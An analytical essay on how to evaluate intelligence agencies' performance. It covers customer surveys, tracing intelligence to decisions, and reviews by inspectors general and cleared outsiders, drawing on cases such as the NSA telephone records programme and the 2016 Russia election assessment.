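ASIO sent the 2023–24 questionnaire to 55 key customers, and 39 (71 per cent) replied. All were federal bodies or state law enforcement partners. Each cell below gives the percentage who rated ASIO's advice HIGH, then the percentage who rated it MEDIUM or higher.

| Advice on | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage and foreign interference: operations | not given / 89 | 80 / 92 | 68 / 96 | 100 / 100 |
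| Espionage and foreign interference: policy | not given / 100 | 73 / 97 | 64 / 95 | 88 / 100 |
| Terrorism: operations | 58 / 93 | 84 / 100 | 78 / 96 | 71 / 100 |
| Terrorism: policy | 56 / 100 | 71 / 100 | 63 / 100 | 71 / 94 |

The results are good, and ASIO deserves credit for publishing them, but it had changed its target. In 2022–23 it wanted 80 per cent of customers to rate each kind of advice HIGH, and all four scores fell short. For 2023–24 it wanted 90 per cent to rate each kind MEDIUM or higher, and it recorded all four targets as "achieved". The 2022–23 scores would also have met this new target. Both terrorism scores for 2023–24 were too low to meet the earlier one.

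The easier target is defensible, because much sound advice cannot give a customer options. But the 2023–24 report still describes the terrorism measure as the percentage of customers who confirm a HIGH impact. A reader who saw only that description and the word "achieved" would not guess that 29 per cent had chosen something lower. The scores are therefore a better basis than the verdicts for comparing an agency's results over time.

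With so few respondents, the scores can also swing widely. If all 39 customers had answered a question, each answer would count for about 2.6 percentage points. Fewer may have answered, because ASIO asked people to rate only the work that applied to their role. No whole number of people out of 39 equals 88 per cent, so that score must be based on a different number of answers, which the annual report does not give. The rise from 68 to 100 per cent in the first row could reflect a real improvement, a few people changing their minds, or different people replying.

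### The customers who did not reply

Suppose an agency sends a survey to 200 customers. Sixty reply, and 54 of them are satisfied, so the agency reports 90 per cent satisfaction. But the true share among all 200 could be as low as 27 per cent (54 customers), if none of the 140 who didn't reply is satisfied, or as high as 97 per cent (194 customers), if all of them are.

In general, if *r* is the response rate and *s* is the satisfied share of those who replied, the true share lies between

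*r* × *s* and *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − *r*, here 70 percentage points, however satisfied the respondents were. Customers choose whether to reply, and those who find the reports useless may well not, so a conventional margin of error would understate the uncertainty. It would treat the 60 replies as a random sample of the 200 and give a margin of about six points either way.

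The extremes are unlikely, and an evaluator can narrow the range with a small follow-up survey. The agency could pick 30 of the 140 officials who did not reply at random and keep telephoning until all 30 answer. If 18 of them (60 per cent) are satisfied, about 84 of the 140 probably are. Adding the original 54 gives 138 out of 200, or 69 per cent. Thirty is a small sample, so the estimate is rough, but it is much better evidence than the original 90 per cent. Sending another reminder to all 140 would probably bring in more replies but still miss the least interested officials.

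ASIO's response rate leaves much less doubt, but still too much to show that it met its 90 per cent target. Even if a question had applied to all 55 customers and all 39 who replied had given a favourable rating, the true share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 71 to 100 per cent. ASIO would have needed at least 50 favourable replies to be certain of reaching 90 per cent.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. ASIO surveyed customers who frequently received its advice on espionage or terrorism. An official who stopped using the reports years ago would probably not be on that list. In 2016–17 ASIO's intelligence reports went to more than 130 government organisations in Australia, so a list of 55 frequent recipients may contain mostly its closest customers. An evaluator should also survey former and occasional customers, and report their answers separately.

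### Results without numbers

The Australian Signals Directorate intercepts foreign communications and defends the country's computer networks. Its annual report, ASD (2025), sets a target for signals intelligence that customers should "confirm" the high impact of its products. The report lists the result as "Met" and says that customers were satisfied, citing the agency's regular contact with them as evidence. It gives no number of customers, response rate or score for this target. The target also doesn't specify how many customers have to confirm the impact, so a few friendly ones might be enough.

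For its cyber security work, by contrast, ASD promises that technical help will be available at least 99 per cent of the time, and it publishes the number of calls to its hotline. Secrecy partly explains the difference. ASD sends classified details of its performance to a parliamentary committee, and it has good reason not to reveal which intercepted message changed which decision. But an enemy would probably learn little from the number of officials who filled in a form, and ASIO has published such numbers for years.

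ASIO's latest update, in its section of the government's May 2026 budget papers (*Australian Security Intelligence Organisation*), is less informative. It still lists customers' confirmation of ASIO's impact as a performance measure, but gives no level of impact or percentage and reports only that the 2025–26 result is on track to be "achieved". The annual report normally gives fuller figures.

An agency that surveys its own customers also chooses the questions, the recipients and the target. Australia partly addresses this through the Office of National Intelligence, which leads the country's intelligence agencies. The Strategist's *Ten issues facing the new director-general of national intelligence* mentions the office's "often-overlooked role" in evaluating how well the agencies meet customers' requirements. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence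 Review* proposed that the department also help evaluate support to policymakers. This would move some of the judging from the producers to a customer, but it would also bring a new bias, since a department that advises the Prime Minister may dislike intelligence that contradicts its advice.

The same review found that ministers often take office with almost no experience of intelligence and get no standard briefing on what each agency does or which products they can ask for. A new minister may be delighted with a report because he has nothing to compare it with, or unhappy because nobody told him a better one existed. Surveys should therefore record how long each customer has been receiving intelligence.

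### Pleasing the customer

The main objection to these surveys is that officials may reward reports for being agreeable or exciting. They usually give their rating before anyone knows whether the report was right. A confident, well-written account of an enemy's weakness can earn top marks and prove false months later, and nobody goes back to change the marks. Officials also have a stake in their policies, and they have sometimes dismissed people after unwelcome assessments. An agency that needs 90 per cent approval has a reason not to tell them that a policy is failing.

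Some of the best evidence that excitement misleads customers comes from the Iraq war. Whitlock and Strickland, in *Assessing the Value of Intelligence*, describe how American ground forces kept asking for more drone video. Units used much of it to search roads for hidden bombs. Occasionally a camera caught an insurgent planting one, and the recording made a captivating success story. But soldiers and other people on the ground found the overwhelming majority of the bombs that were cleared, and the video made almost no difference. Commanders surveyed at the time would very likely have rated it highly.

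Customers can also misjudge what they need. Before drones were common, the military formally requested large numbers of very short video clips because people expected to use the technology that way. In practice, units often wanted to watch a few places for hours. Whitlock and Strickland conclude that agreeing with customers is different from serving their needs, and that users tend to ask for a particular aircraft or sensor when they should describe the problem they want to solve.

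Defenders of surveys reply that intelligence nobody uses has no value, however accurate it is. The Yugoslavia estimate is an example of accurate intelligence that went unused. The Australian review says that the US, Britain and their close intelligence partners generally hold agencies mainly responsible for getting busy policymakers' attention. Analysts who ignore policymakers' feedback can end up writing for other analysts instead.

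That justifies finding out whether customers use a report, but not treating their approval as proof of quality. Officials made heavy use of the mistaken reports about Iraqi weapons. The reply also relies on too narrow a definition of use. A report that a neighbouring army is only on exercise may rightly lead a minister to do nothing, and it will look worthless if the survey covers only decisions that changed.

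An evaluator can test whether officials give higher ratings to reports that agree with them. Before a report goes out, someone records what the official already thinks about the question. The evaluator then compares the ratings of reports of similar quality that did and did not agree with the official. If the reports that did not agree consistently score lower, the ratings partly measure agreement. It would also help to ask for a second rating six months later, when the official knows more about what happened. Publishing satisfaction ratings beside a measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score, would show whether satisfaction was rising while forecasts got worse.

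### Following the intelligence to a decision

An evaluator can try to trace what a report changed instead of asking customers to rate it. The easiest way is to collect case studies. One case study from ASIO covers its advice on the risks of officials working remotely from overseas. The agency that handles Australian security clearances told ASIO that it had used the advice to persuade departments to be stricter about requests to work this way. This is more informative than a rating of 8 out of 9 because it identifies the customer and what the customer did, and somebody could check it.

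An agency chooses its own case studies. ASIO's performance measure for influence required at least one case in which its advice led to an operational outcome or a policy reform, and an organisation of its size would almost certainly find one each year. A case study also rarely shows what would have happened without the intelligence, or whether the change was an improvement. Stricter rules on remote work, for example, might have protected secrets or merely inconvenienced people.

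Whitlock and Strickland, two consultants, worked on a much larger scale. From 2006, their teams applied operations research, the mathematical study of how operations perform, to American intelligence in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their most ambitious published example dates from 2007, when special forces hunting al-Qaeda leaders in Iraq asked for the equivalent of 30 drone systems. The Pentagon was considering limiting the whole Predator fleet to 21, so it wanted to know which kinds of intelligence led to successful raids.

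The team started with a catalogue of 2,500 raids, which recorded each raid's time, place and outcome. It then gathered tens of millions of intelligence records, including the position of drone cameras about every five seconds and more than 50,000 interrogation reports, from which computer scripts extracted names and map coordinates. The team drew a circle of 100 metres around each location and checked which intelligence overlapped with which raid, then repeated the test with distances of up to 500 metres. It also compared names and dates to see which source had first identified the person the soldiers were after.

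From this the team ranked 13 kinds of intelligence by how much they helped to find a target, keep track of it and carry out the raid. Drone video came top at every stage, even in finding people, which surprised everyone. Radar that detects moving vehicles contributed only modestly, although it had vocal supporters and the Pentagon's strategy relied heavily on it. A general satisfaction score for drone video would have been little help, because the same cameras were excellent for following one man for hours but, as the study of roadside bombs found, nearly useless for searching long stretches of road.

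The method can still be wrong, because a match in place and time does not prove that the intelligence led to the raid. If a radar has recorded something within 100 metres of half the buildings in a district, it will match about half the raids there by chance. Commanders also send drones to watch houses that another source has already identified, which could make the video seem more useful than it was. Comparing names and dates deals with some of these problems, but the published summary does not give the figures needed to check how much. And a list of raids leaves out cases where a commander used intelligence to avoid raiding the wrong house.

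The two consultants devised the method and had an interest in promoting it, and the full assessments are classified. Much of the public support for it is praise from generals, including James Cartwright, who sponsored some of the work. This praise reflects the views of very few customers. However, the work did produce findings that its sponsors had not expected. In one of these, from an earlier study, the consultants' own data contradicted their guess that spreading Predator drones over more bases would produce more hours of video.

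That earlier study also shows that records can reveal things customers may not know. Planners throughout the Pentagon assumed that each Predator system, with its four aircraft, delivered video around the clock. Flight data showed that it delivered much less, because of a limitation in the ground equipment. The team calculated that if this were fixed and the choice of targets changed somewhat, 13 to 17 systems could meet the demand for video, instead of the planned 21. If the Pentagon had just asked commanders whether they were satisfied, it would have learned only that they wanted more.

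Tracing of this kind needs many similar events with a recorded time, place and result, such as raids and perhaps arrests or seizures of smuggled goods. A minister's decision on whether to recognise a new government does not fit that pattern, so for most finished intelligence an evaluator has to ask people. The evaluator can still work backwards, starting from a decision instead of an operation. The evaluator could pick 30 decisions at random from the minutes of a national security committee, find out which reports the members had received, and ask them separately what they had learned from those reports and what they would have done without them. Unlike a collection of case studies, the sample would include decisions in which intelligence played no part. An agency could not do this alone, because the minutes belong to the officials who use its reports.

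## Sending in inspectors and cleared outsiders

People need permission to read secret files before they can compare an agency's reports with a committee's minutes or check a director's claim that his agency has stopped dozens of attacks. An inspector general is an official watchdog inside a department or agency, with legal powers to see its files and question its staff. A cleared reviewer is an outsider given access to the agency's secrets to judge it. The public cannot see what these people saw, so it has to decide how much to believe them based on how they worked.

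### Who may look inside

| Watchdog | What it can see | Whom it reports to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | The files and staff of its own department or agency | The head of the department, and Congress | An unclassified version of its findings |
| Legislative committee | Budgets, private briefings and the files that agencies hand over | The legislature | Reports with the secret parts cut or in an annex |
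| Audit office | Spending records, and other files if the agency cooperates | The legislature | Audit reports, though those on intelligence may stay secret |
| Standing oversight board | Secret files on subjects within its remit | In the United States, the President and Congress | Unclassified reports, after officials check them for secrets |
| One-off reviewer | Whatever the government agrees to show | Whoever ordered the review | Whatever that person allows |

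Most of these rights have exceptions. The US Secretary of Defense can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, although Congress must then receive an explanation. American auditors made no progress with the CIA in the 1990s. *Plots, murders, and money* (Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen, 2018), a study of oversight bodies in both countries, reports that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has helped British auditors by asking them to check whether particular projects were worth the money.

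### How to test a secret success

Suppose an agency says that a surveillance programme has helped to stop 40 plots. A cleared reviewer can test the claim in five steps.

1. List every claim. The reviewer asks for all 40 cases, with a sentence on what the programme did in each, and does not let the agency swap cases later.
2. Obtain the files. These should date from the time of the case, because a summary that the agency writes for the reviewer is partly a sales document.
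3. Ask what the programme added. The reviewer works out what investigators knew the day before the programme's information arrived and what they did differently the day after.
4. Ask whether other means would have sufficed. If an ordinary court order would have produced the same telephone number, the reviewer also asks how long it would have taken and whether the delay would have mattered.
5. Publish the count. The reviewer might report that 25 of the 40 cases relied on a different programme, ten repeated what the police already knew, four saved time and one depended on the programme.

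Such a count would reveal no source or target. But the agency's list leaves out every time the programme produced nothing or sent investigators after the wrong person, so the reviewer should also draw a random sample from the log of all searches.

### The American telephone records

In June 2013 The Guardian used documents leaked by a contractor, Edward Snowden, to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. If an official had reasonable grounds to suspect that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

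The intelligence agencies defended their surveillance with a list of 54 counterterrorism cases in which it had "contributed to a success story". Thirteen senators asked an independent agency with five members to investigate and to report publicly. The result was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). (Section 215 is the part of the Patriot Act that the government relied on.)

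The list of 54 cases covered two programmes, one that collected telephone records and one that collected the emails and calls of foreigners abroad. Only 12 of the cases involved the telephone records. For those 12, the board read classified files, sent the agencies follow-up questions and watched the NSA demonstrate its system. It then sorted the cases by seven kinds of value, and a case could count under more than one.

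| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
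| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The best-known case was a plan to bomb the New York subway in September 2009. The NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and saw someone in the United States ask him about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi gave up the plan when he realised the authorities were watching him. The one concrete result from the telephone records was a number belonging to his accomplice Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his link to Zazi, and did not arrest him until the following January, so the speed of the search made no apparent difference.

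In two other well-known cases, the records only repeated what the FBI had learned in other ways. One was an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange, and the other was the investigation of David Headley, who helped organise the 2008 attack on Mumbai.

The programme's strongest case was Basaaly Moalin's. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia because of the militant group al-Shabaab, and found an indirect link to a number in San Diego. The tip led the FBI to Moalin, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending the group money. But he was not planning an attack, the FBI had investigated him before, and his number had already come up in other open investigations. The board thought the FBI might well have found him without the tip.

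Officials also argued that the programme could have helped prevent the attacks of September 2001. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where he was calling from. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for the records of calls to that number without collecting everyone else's.

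Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down. The board answered that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks, including Zazi's, and said it saw little reason to expect better in future. The number of plots stopped would not settle this alone, because a programme that helped to stop one every three years on average would still have about a 10 per cent chance of stopping none in seven years. The board's review of individual cases is stronger evidence, because it found almost nothing that investigators could not have obtained by asking for particular suspects' records.

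The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism" and that the government should end it. Two members disagreed that the intrusion on privacy was out of proportion to the benefit, but the chairman told Congress that ten of the twelve recommendations were unanimous.

A year later, EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that the government had not ended the programme. Congress ended it in 2015. In *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*, Landau and Lubin (2020) studied its replacement, under which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order to obtain them. According to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA eventually halted that programme too, after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its technical and legal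 problems.

### The British bulk powers

In 2016 the British government asked Parliament to put four "bulk" powers into a new law. These powers let the intelligence agencies intercept communications, acquire records of communications, hack equipment and hold personal datasets, all on a scale that affects many people who aren't suspected of anything. After pressure from the opposition and from campaigners, the government appointed David Anderson, a barrister and its independent reviewer of terrorism laws, to check whether the agencies needed these powers. According to the civil liberties group Liberty (2016), he had about two months.

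In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016) describes putting the agencies to "strict proof of what they assert". His team included a former director of technology at GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. The third member was a barrister who had acted in the interests of suspects in secret hearings. They questioned about 85 intelligence officials and looked at some 60 case studies, many alongside the intelligence reports written at the time.

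Anderson saw little point in asking prosecutors, because even fairly expert users of intelligence tended not to know how the agencies had obtained it. Customer surveys have the same limit, since a minister can say that a report was useful but usually not whether a particular programme was responsible for it.

For each case, Anderson asked whether the power had made a "significant contribution" to identifying, understanding or acting on a threat or an opportunity. His team then asked whether other methods would have worked. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, for example, GCHQ used bulk interception to locate the hostages within 72 hours. The content of intercepted messages showed that the hostages were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. The team asked why GCHQ had not applied for a warrant covering only the kidnappers' communications, and accepted that this was not practical where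 the kidnappers were.

Anderson knew that a few good stories would not prove a power's overall worth. He asked how often the agencies used each power, what had gone wrong, and what they had written about it internally, including anything that hurt their case. The agencies called this last request unprecedented but handed over many unredacted documents, some of which discussed shortcomings and failures. Such papers are good evidence because officials have less reason to exaggerate when deciding how to spend their own budget than when addressing a reviewer.

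He found a proven case for three of the four powers. For bulk hacking, which GCHQ had never used, he found a distinct case that was "not yet proven". He also noted that GCHQ said it used bulk communications records across the whole range of its work but showed him only one case study.

The team examined documents and questioned staff for nine of the 13 case studies on bulk interception. The other four arrived later, and the team could do neither, although Anderson had learned about two of them in earlier work. The agencies chose the case studies, and they kept no count of failed searches of personal datasets, so nobody could work out how often those searches produced anything useful. Anderson reported that just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception. GCHQ therefore relied on it heavily, but the figure doesn't show how many of those reports mattered.

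His report appeared without redactions or a secret annex, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016).

### Why the verdicts differed

| | American telephone records | British bulk powers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 | About 60 |
| Who chose them | The agencies | The agencies |
| Test of value | A concrete difference to an investigation | A significant contribution at any stage |
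| Asked about alternatives | Yes | Yes |
| Weighed value against privacy | Yes | No, the government left this to Parliament |
| Verdict | Minimal value | Proven case for three powers out of four |

Much of the difference comes from the programmes themselves. The NSA could search its telephone records only to trace the contacts of numbers with suspected links to terrorism, and it did so for about 300 numbers in 2012. The closest British power also covered other kinds of communication and allowed more complex analysis. MI5, the domestic security agency, made 20,042 applications to use that data in 2015.

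The board's other work supports this explanation. Later in 2014 it reviewed the NSA programme that collected foreigners' emails and calls, and judged it valuable. Cayford and colleagues report that the board credited the programme with identifying terrorists or plots in about 30 cases. The board could evidently approve of a surveillance programme when it saw results. Anderson considered the email and call programme very similar to one of the main British methods of bulk interception, and he did not dispute the board's verdict on the telephone records.

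But Anderson's test was also easier to pass. He counted it as a benefit when data ruled out a line of enquiry and freed investigators for other work. The American records did this in five of the 12 cases, but the board doubted that this justified collecting everyone's call records. If Anderson had applied his test to the American cases, some would probably have passed.

Anderson had a good reason for using the easier test. Investigators usually combine many scraps of information, so a reviewer who credits only the decisive scrap will undervalue the rest. But the easier test risks crediting too much, because almost anything an agency uses every day contributes to something. Asking about alternatives guards against this, but Anderson concludes only that other methods were "often" slower or more dangerous and that "in many cases" no realistic one existed. With a table like the board's, Parliament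 could have seen how many cases he meant.

Publication also lets readers catch mistakes. The board wrote that "there is reason to believe" the FBI might have found Moalin without the programme. Anderson's report misquotes this as "there is no reason to believe", which makes the American programme look more useful than the board thought it was.

### Did Central Command distort its reports on ISIS?

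An inspector general can review analysis as well as collection. In 2015 the Pentagon's inspector general opened an inquiry into US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, after two people in its intelligence directorate complained. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation on Allegations Related to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), the allegations were that senior officials had falsified, distorted, delayed or suppressed intelligence about the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) to make the war look more successful than it was.

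About 30 staff worked on the inquiry. They held more than 150 interviews with 120 witnesses and wrote a 542-page classified report, according to Air University's *DoD Investigation Finds No Evidence of False Intelligence Reporting*. The inspector general also published a shorter, unclassified version.

The investigators did not uphold the most serious allegation, that officials had falsified intelligence. Very few witnesses made this allegation, and none identified a specific report containing false facts or analysis, according to the acting inspector general's testimony, reported by Courthouse News. The investigators also did not find that senior leaders had suppressed or delayed intelligence, or had distorted it systematically or on purpose.

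They did find poor communication, unclear guidance and too little feedback to analysts, and concluded that the intelligence reports should have been better. They made 29 recommendations. They also found that many analysts, about half according to The Washington Times (2017), believed their leaders were distorting intelligence.

A Joint Task Force of members of the House of Representatives had been harsher in a 2016 interim report. It found that management changes from mid-2014 had led Central Command to issue reports inconsistent with the judgements of many of its senior career analysts. The task force also had 71 written comments from an ODNI survey of analysts, 32 of which directly alleged that someone had distorted intelligence to fit a positive story, HSToday reported. Analysts chose whether to comment, so this does not show how many agreed. The task force had its own political interest,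 since its leaders included Mike Pompeo, a Republican examining a Democratic administration's war.

Both sides found support in the inspector general's report. Central Command's commander called the allegations "unsubstantiated" (CENTCOM, 2017). Leading members of the House committees said the report confirmed "numerous problems", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017).

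The inspector general and the task force could both be right, because they asked different questions. A manager who believes a war is going well may soften every gloomy draft without intending to deceive anyone. An inquiry into misconduct would clear that manager, but the customers would still get reports that were too optimistic. A manager who overrules the analysts may also turn out to be right.

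An evaluator could test for such a bias by taking a random sample of reports and having readers score the forecasts in each first draft and final text without knowing which was which. If editing usually made the forecasts more optimistic and less accurate, the command would have a problem whatever its leaders intended.

### What watchdogs usually check

Few watchdogs test whether intelligence work succeeds. Cayford and colleagues read about 150 public documents from American and British oversight bodies, nearly all from 2006 to 2016. They found only two bodies that had tested for themselves whether particular surveillance programmes worked. One was the privacy board. The other was the Pentagon's inspector general, who compared two NSA systems after someone complained in 2002 that the agency had chosen the more expensive and less effective one. The audit broadly agreed with the complaint.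 Public outcry or a complaint prompted the work each time, and neither body was making a routine check. (Anderson's review fell outside the count because he was not a standing oversight body.)

Watchdogs spend much more effort checking whether agencies obey the law than whether their programmes work. The secret court that authorised the telephone records programme found it lawful 35 times. In the opinions that Cayford and colleagues could read, the court considered what national security required but assumed that the programmes it reviewed helped. Its approvals were therefore not evidence that the telephone records were useful, and the privacy board later disputed that the programme was even lawful.

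When oversight bodies do discuss success, they mention plots exposed, crimes prevented, knowledge of how a criminal group works, and speed. They also count the reports a programme generates. Such counts of activity can make a weak programme look effective. The US Attorney General's office defended the telephone records programme by saying that the FBI had opened 27 terrorism investigations between May 2006 and the end of 2008 at least partly because of tips from the records. When the privacy board looked for results over seven years, it found one suspect whom the records had arguably helped to identify.

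Legislative committees mostly ask about effectiveness when discussing money, and they tend to tell the agencies to measure it themselves. Agencies also seem to connect effectiveness with money. *The effectiveness of surveillance technology* (2018), a companion study of what American and British intelligence officials say in public, found that the officials rarely discuss cost but cost drives their formal evaluations. A committee that wants a programme properly tested will probably have most success just before it approves the budget.

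### Depending on the agency

A reviewer with full access still relies on the agency to say which files exist. The privacy board could have gone beyond the agencies' list by drawing its own sample. The NSA searched roughly 300 numbers in 2012, and tracing what came of 50 of them would have been manageable. It would also have shown how often a search wasted the FBI's time.

Agencies usually check a reviewer's report for errors and secrets before publication, which gives them a chance to soften it. The privacy board showed the agencies its draft account of the facts about effectiveness, but not its conclusions, and stated that the security check had not affected its analysis. Anderson wrote that the agencies' checks led to relatively minor changes and that nobody pressed him to alter his views. If a report lacks a statement like this, readers have a reason to doubt it.

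Reviewers can also come to see things as the agency does, which scholars of regulation call capture. Secrecy makes this more likely because few people are eligible to do reviews. The clearance that Anderson's team needed takes about six months, or four if rushed, so he could recruit only people who already had it. His technical expert knew GCHQ from the inside and could challenge its engineers, but someone who helped run an agency's systems may be inclined to think them worthwhile. Anderson partly made up for this by taking questions from Liberty, academics and a former NSA technical director who thought bulk collection swamped analysts with data, and he put many of their points to the agencies. A government could do better by clearing a varied group of outsiders before it needs them.

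### Removing the watchdogs

In January 2025, days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals broke the law. She did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

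The offices and their legal powers survived. But an inspector general who expects to lose the job over an unwelcome finding may be slower to make one, and outsiders would struggle to tell because they would only see fewer critical reports. An evaluator who reads a favourable report should check who was in charge when the work began and whether that person was still there at the end.

Trump also dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that month. That left one member, two short of the quorum the board needs to open and publish a full inquiry like that of 2014. Two of the dismissed members sued, and another judge, Reggie Walton, ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold. The board can keep its name and website even when it can't act, so it is worth checking how many members it has before relying on it.

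A government can also disable a board by leaving its seats empty. When Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board independent, the old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed no new members until August 2012. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records throughout that period.

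## When the grader has a stake in the result

In 2025 and 2026, senior American officials announced that intelligence reports from earlier presidencies had broken the tradecraft standards. The officials had political reasons to want that verdict, so it is suspect, though it could still be right. Outsiders cannot see the reviewers' motives, but they can often find out what the reviewers read, who chose it, and whether the published reasons support the officials' claims.

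### Three reviews of the 2016 election assessment

In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency, President Obama told the intelligence agencies to report what they knew about Russian interference in the election. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA finished their most secret version on 30 December and released a public one a week later. They judged that President Putin had ordered a campaign to undermine Americans' faith in their democracy and to damage Hillary Clinton, and that he had "aspired" to help Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that last judgement, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

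Three groups later graded the assessment.

| | Senate committee | CIA | House committee majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2020 | July 2025 | July 2025, last revised in 2020 |
| Reviewers | Both parties, under a Republican chairman | The agency's own Directorate of Analysis | Republican staff |
| Evidence | Source documents, and 25 interviews and hearings with over 40 officers | Papers the CIA had given to Congress | Over 1,000 documents and 20 interviews |
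| Verdict on the whole | Sound | Defensible | Most judgements sound |
| Verdict on "aspired" | Both confidence levels justified | Plausible, but "high" was too high | Broke six analytic standards |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* explains its method most fully. It says the senators asked whether the intelligence supported each main conclusion, whether the tradecraft was sound, and whether they accepted the conclusion. They found no significant tradecraft problems, but they criticised a thin account of earlier Russian interference and an outdated annex on Russian television.

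The committee also checked footnotes against their sources. One FBI document did not match its footnote and instead summarised the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that Clinton's campaign had paid for. According to pages the Senate Intelligence Committee first published with heavy redactions, the FBI withdrew the document as a mistake and supplied the right one in January 2018, about ten months after the committee received the original set.

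The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) is much harsher about the process. The assessment's main authors had less than a week to write a draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau were not involved. One working day before the analysts met to agree on the text, the CIA's director, John Brennan, told his staff that the agency heads already had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. But the reviewers also found much of the tradecraft robust and thought the assessment was more rigorous than most.

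The House staff spent about 1,400 hours on the assessment and its sources, mostly in a CIA vault, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Background on Development of the 2017 HPSCI Majority Staff Report* (2025). The agencies did not let them search the raw intelligence themselves. The staff found most of the assessment's judgements sound, but not the claims that Putin preferred Trump and hoped to help him, Pentchoukov (2025) reported.

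### Did the evidence justify "high confidence"?

According to an annex to the 2016 assessment, "high confidence" generally meant that a judgement rested on high-quality information from multiple sources. But the assessment emphasised a single secret CIA report for the claim that Putin aspired to help Trump.

The first draft grouped all three Russian aims. Everyone at the meeting was comfortable with high confidence in the aims of undermining democracy and damaging Clinton, which had several good sources. The NSA and a few others objected to giving the third aim, helping Trump, the same rating, so the authors separated it. The separate judgement rested on the secret report, the public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and the reasoning that in a two-person race, hurting Clinton helped Trump. Two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia advised Brennan to remove it, saying it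 was weakly supported and unnecessary.

Even the secret report was ambiguous. One senior CIA officer said of its key clause that "five people read it five ways". *Gabbard releases more Russia documents to accuse Obama of 'manufacturing' intelligence*, by Herb and Lillis, reported that the House staff called it a "scant, unclear and unverifiable fragment of a sentence". The CIA reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and concluded that the authors' reading of the clause fitted that intelligence best, but they thought the NSA's moderate confidence was closer to the standards.

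On the label alone, the CIA reviewers have the better argument, because one ambiguous report is not multiple sources. The senators called the disagreement reasonable and said both sides had justified their positions. They may have had a good answer to the point about sources, but most of their discussion of it is redacted. Herb and Lillis note that outsiders cannot compare the House and Senate reviews properly because much of the Senate's documentation is still secret.

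The CIA reviewers also found that the assessment left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. The House staff added that Russia had held back damaging material about Clinton until after the vote, which is odd if it was trying to defeat her. Russia might have expected her to win and saved the material to weaken her presidency. Either way, the assessment should have discussed the evidence against its conclusion, as the standard on alternatives requires.

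A judgement can be true even if the agencies were too confident in it. *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (DiResta, 2025) describes how the Senate committee gave social media data to separate research teams without telling them who else was involved. The two teams that finished both found that Russian accounts had promoted Trump and attacked Clinton. DiResta led one of the teams, so she is defending her own work, but the other team's agreement is good support. This evidence is relevant to whether Putin wanted Trump to win, but because it came later, it cannot show that the agencies had enough evidence for high confidence in December 2016.

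The reviews also contradict each other on how the agencies used the Steele dossier. The senators wrote that the agencies did not use it in the body of the assessment or to support any judgement. The CIA reviewers wrote that the main text of the most secret version referred to an annex on the dossier as the fourth item supporting the "aspired" judgement. The House staff agreed with the CIA reviewers. The analysts testified that they did not rely on the dossier. The senators may have meant only that, but their wording was too broad.

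### Findings that hurt the finder

A reviewer's finding is more persuasive when the reviewer would have preferred the opposite. The Senate committee had a Republican majority when it endorsed an assessment that a Republican president had spent years deriding. Its members were unanimous, according to *Republican-led review backs intelligence findings on Russian interference* (Fandos and Barnes, 2020). The House staff's acceptance of most of the judgements is persuasive for the same reason.

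The CIA's reviewers had mixed interests. They worked for John Ratcliffe, who ordered the review. Stars and Stripes (2025) describes him as having been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress, so calling the assessment defensible was unlikely to please him. But the reviewers were also judging their own directorate, and they put much of the blame on former agency heads. That may be fair, since the heads did interfere, but it was also convenient for career analysts.

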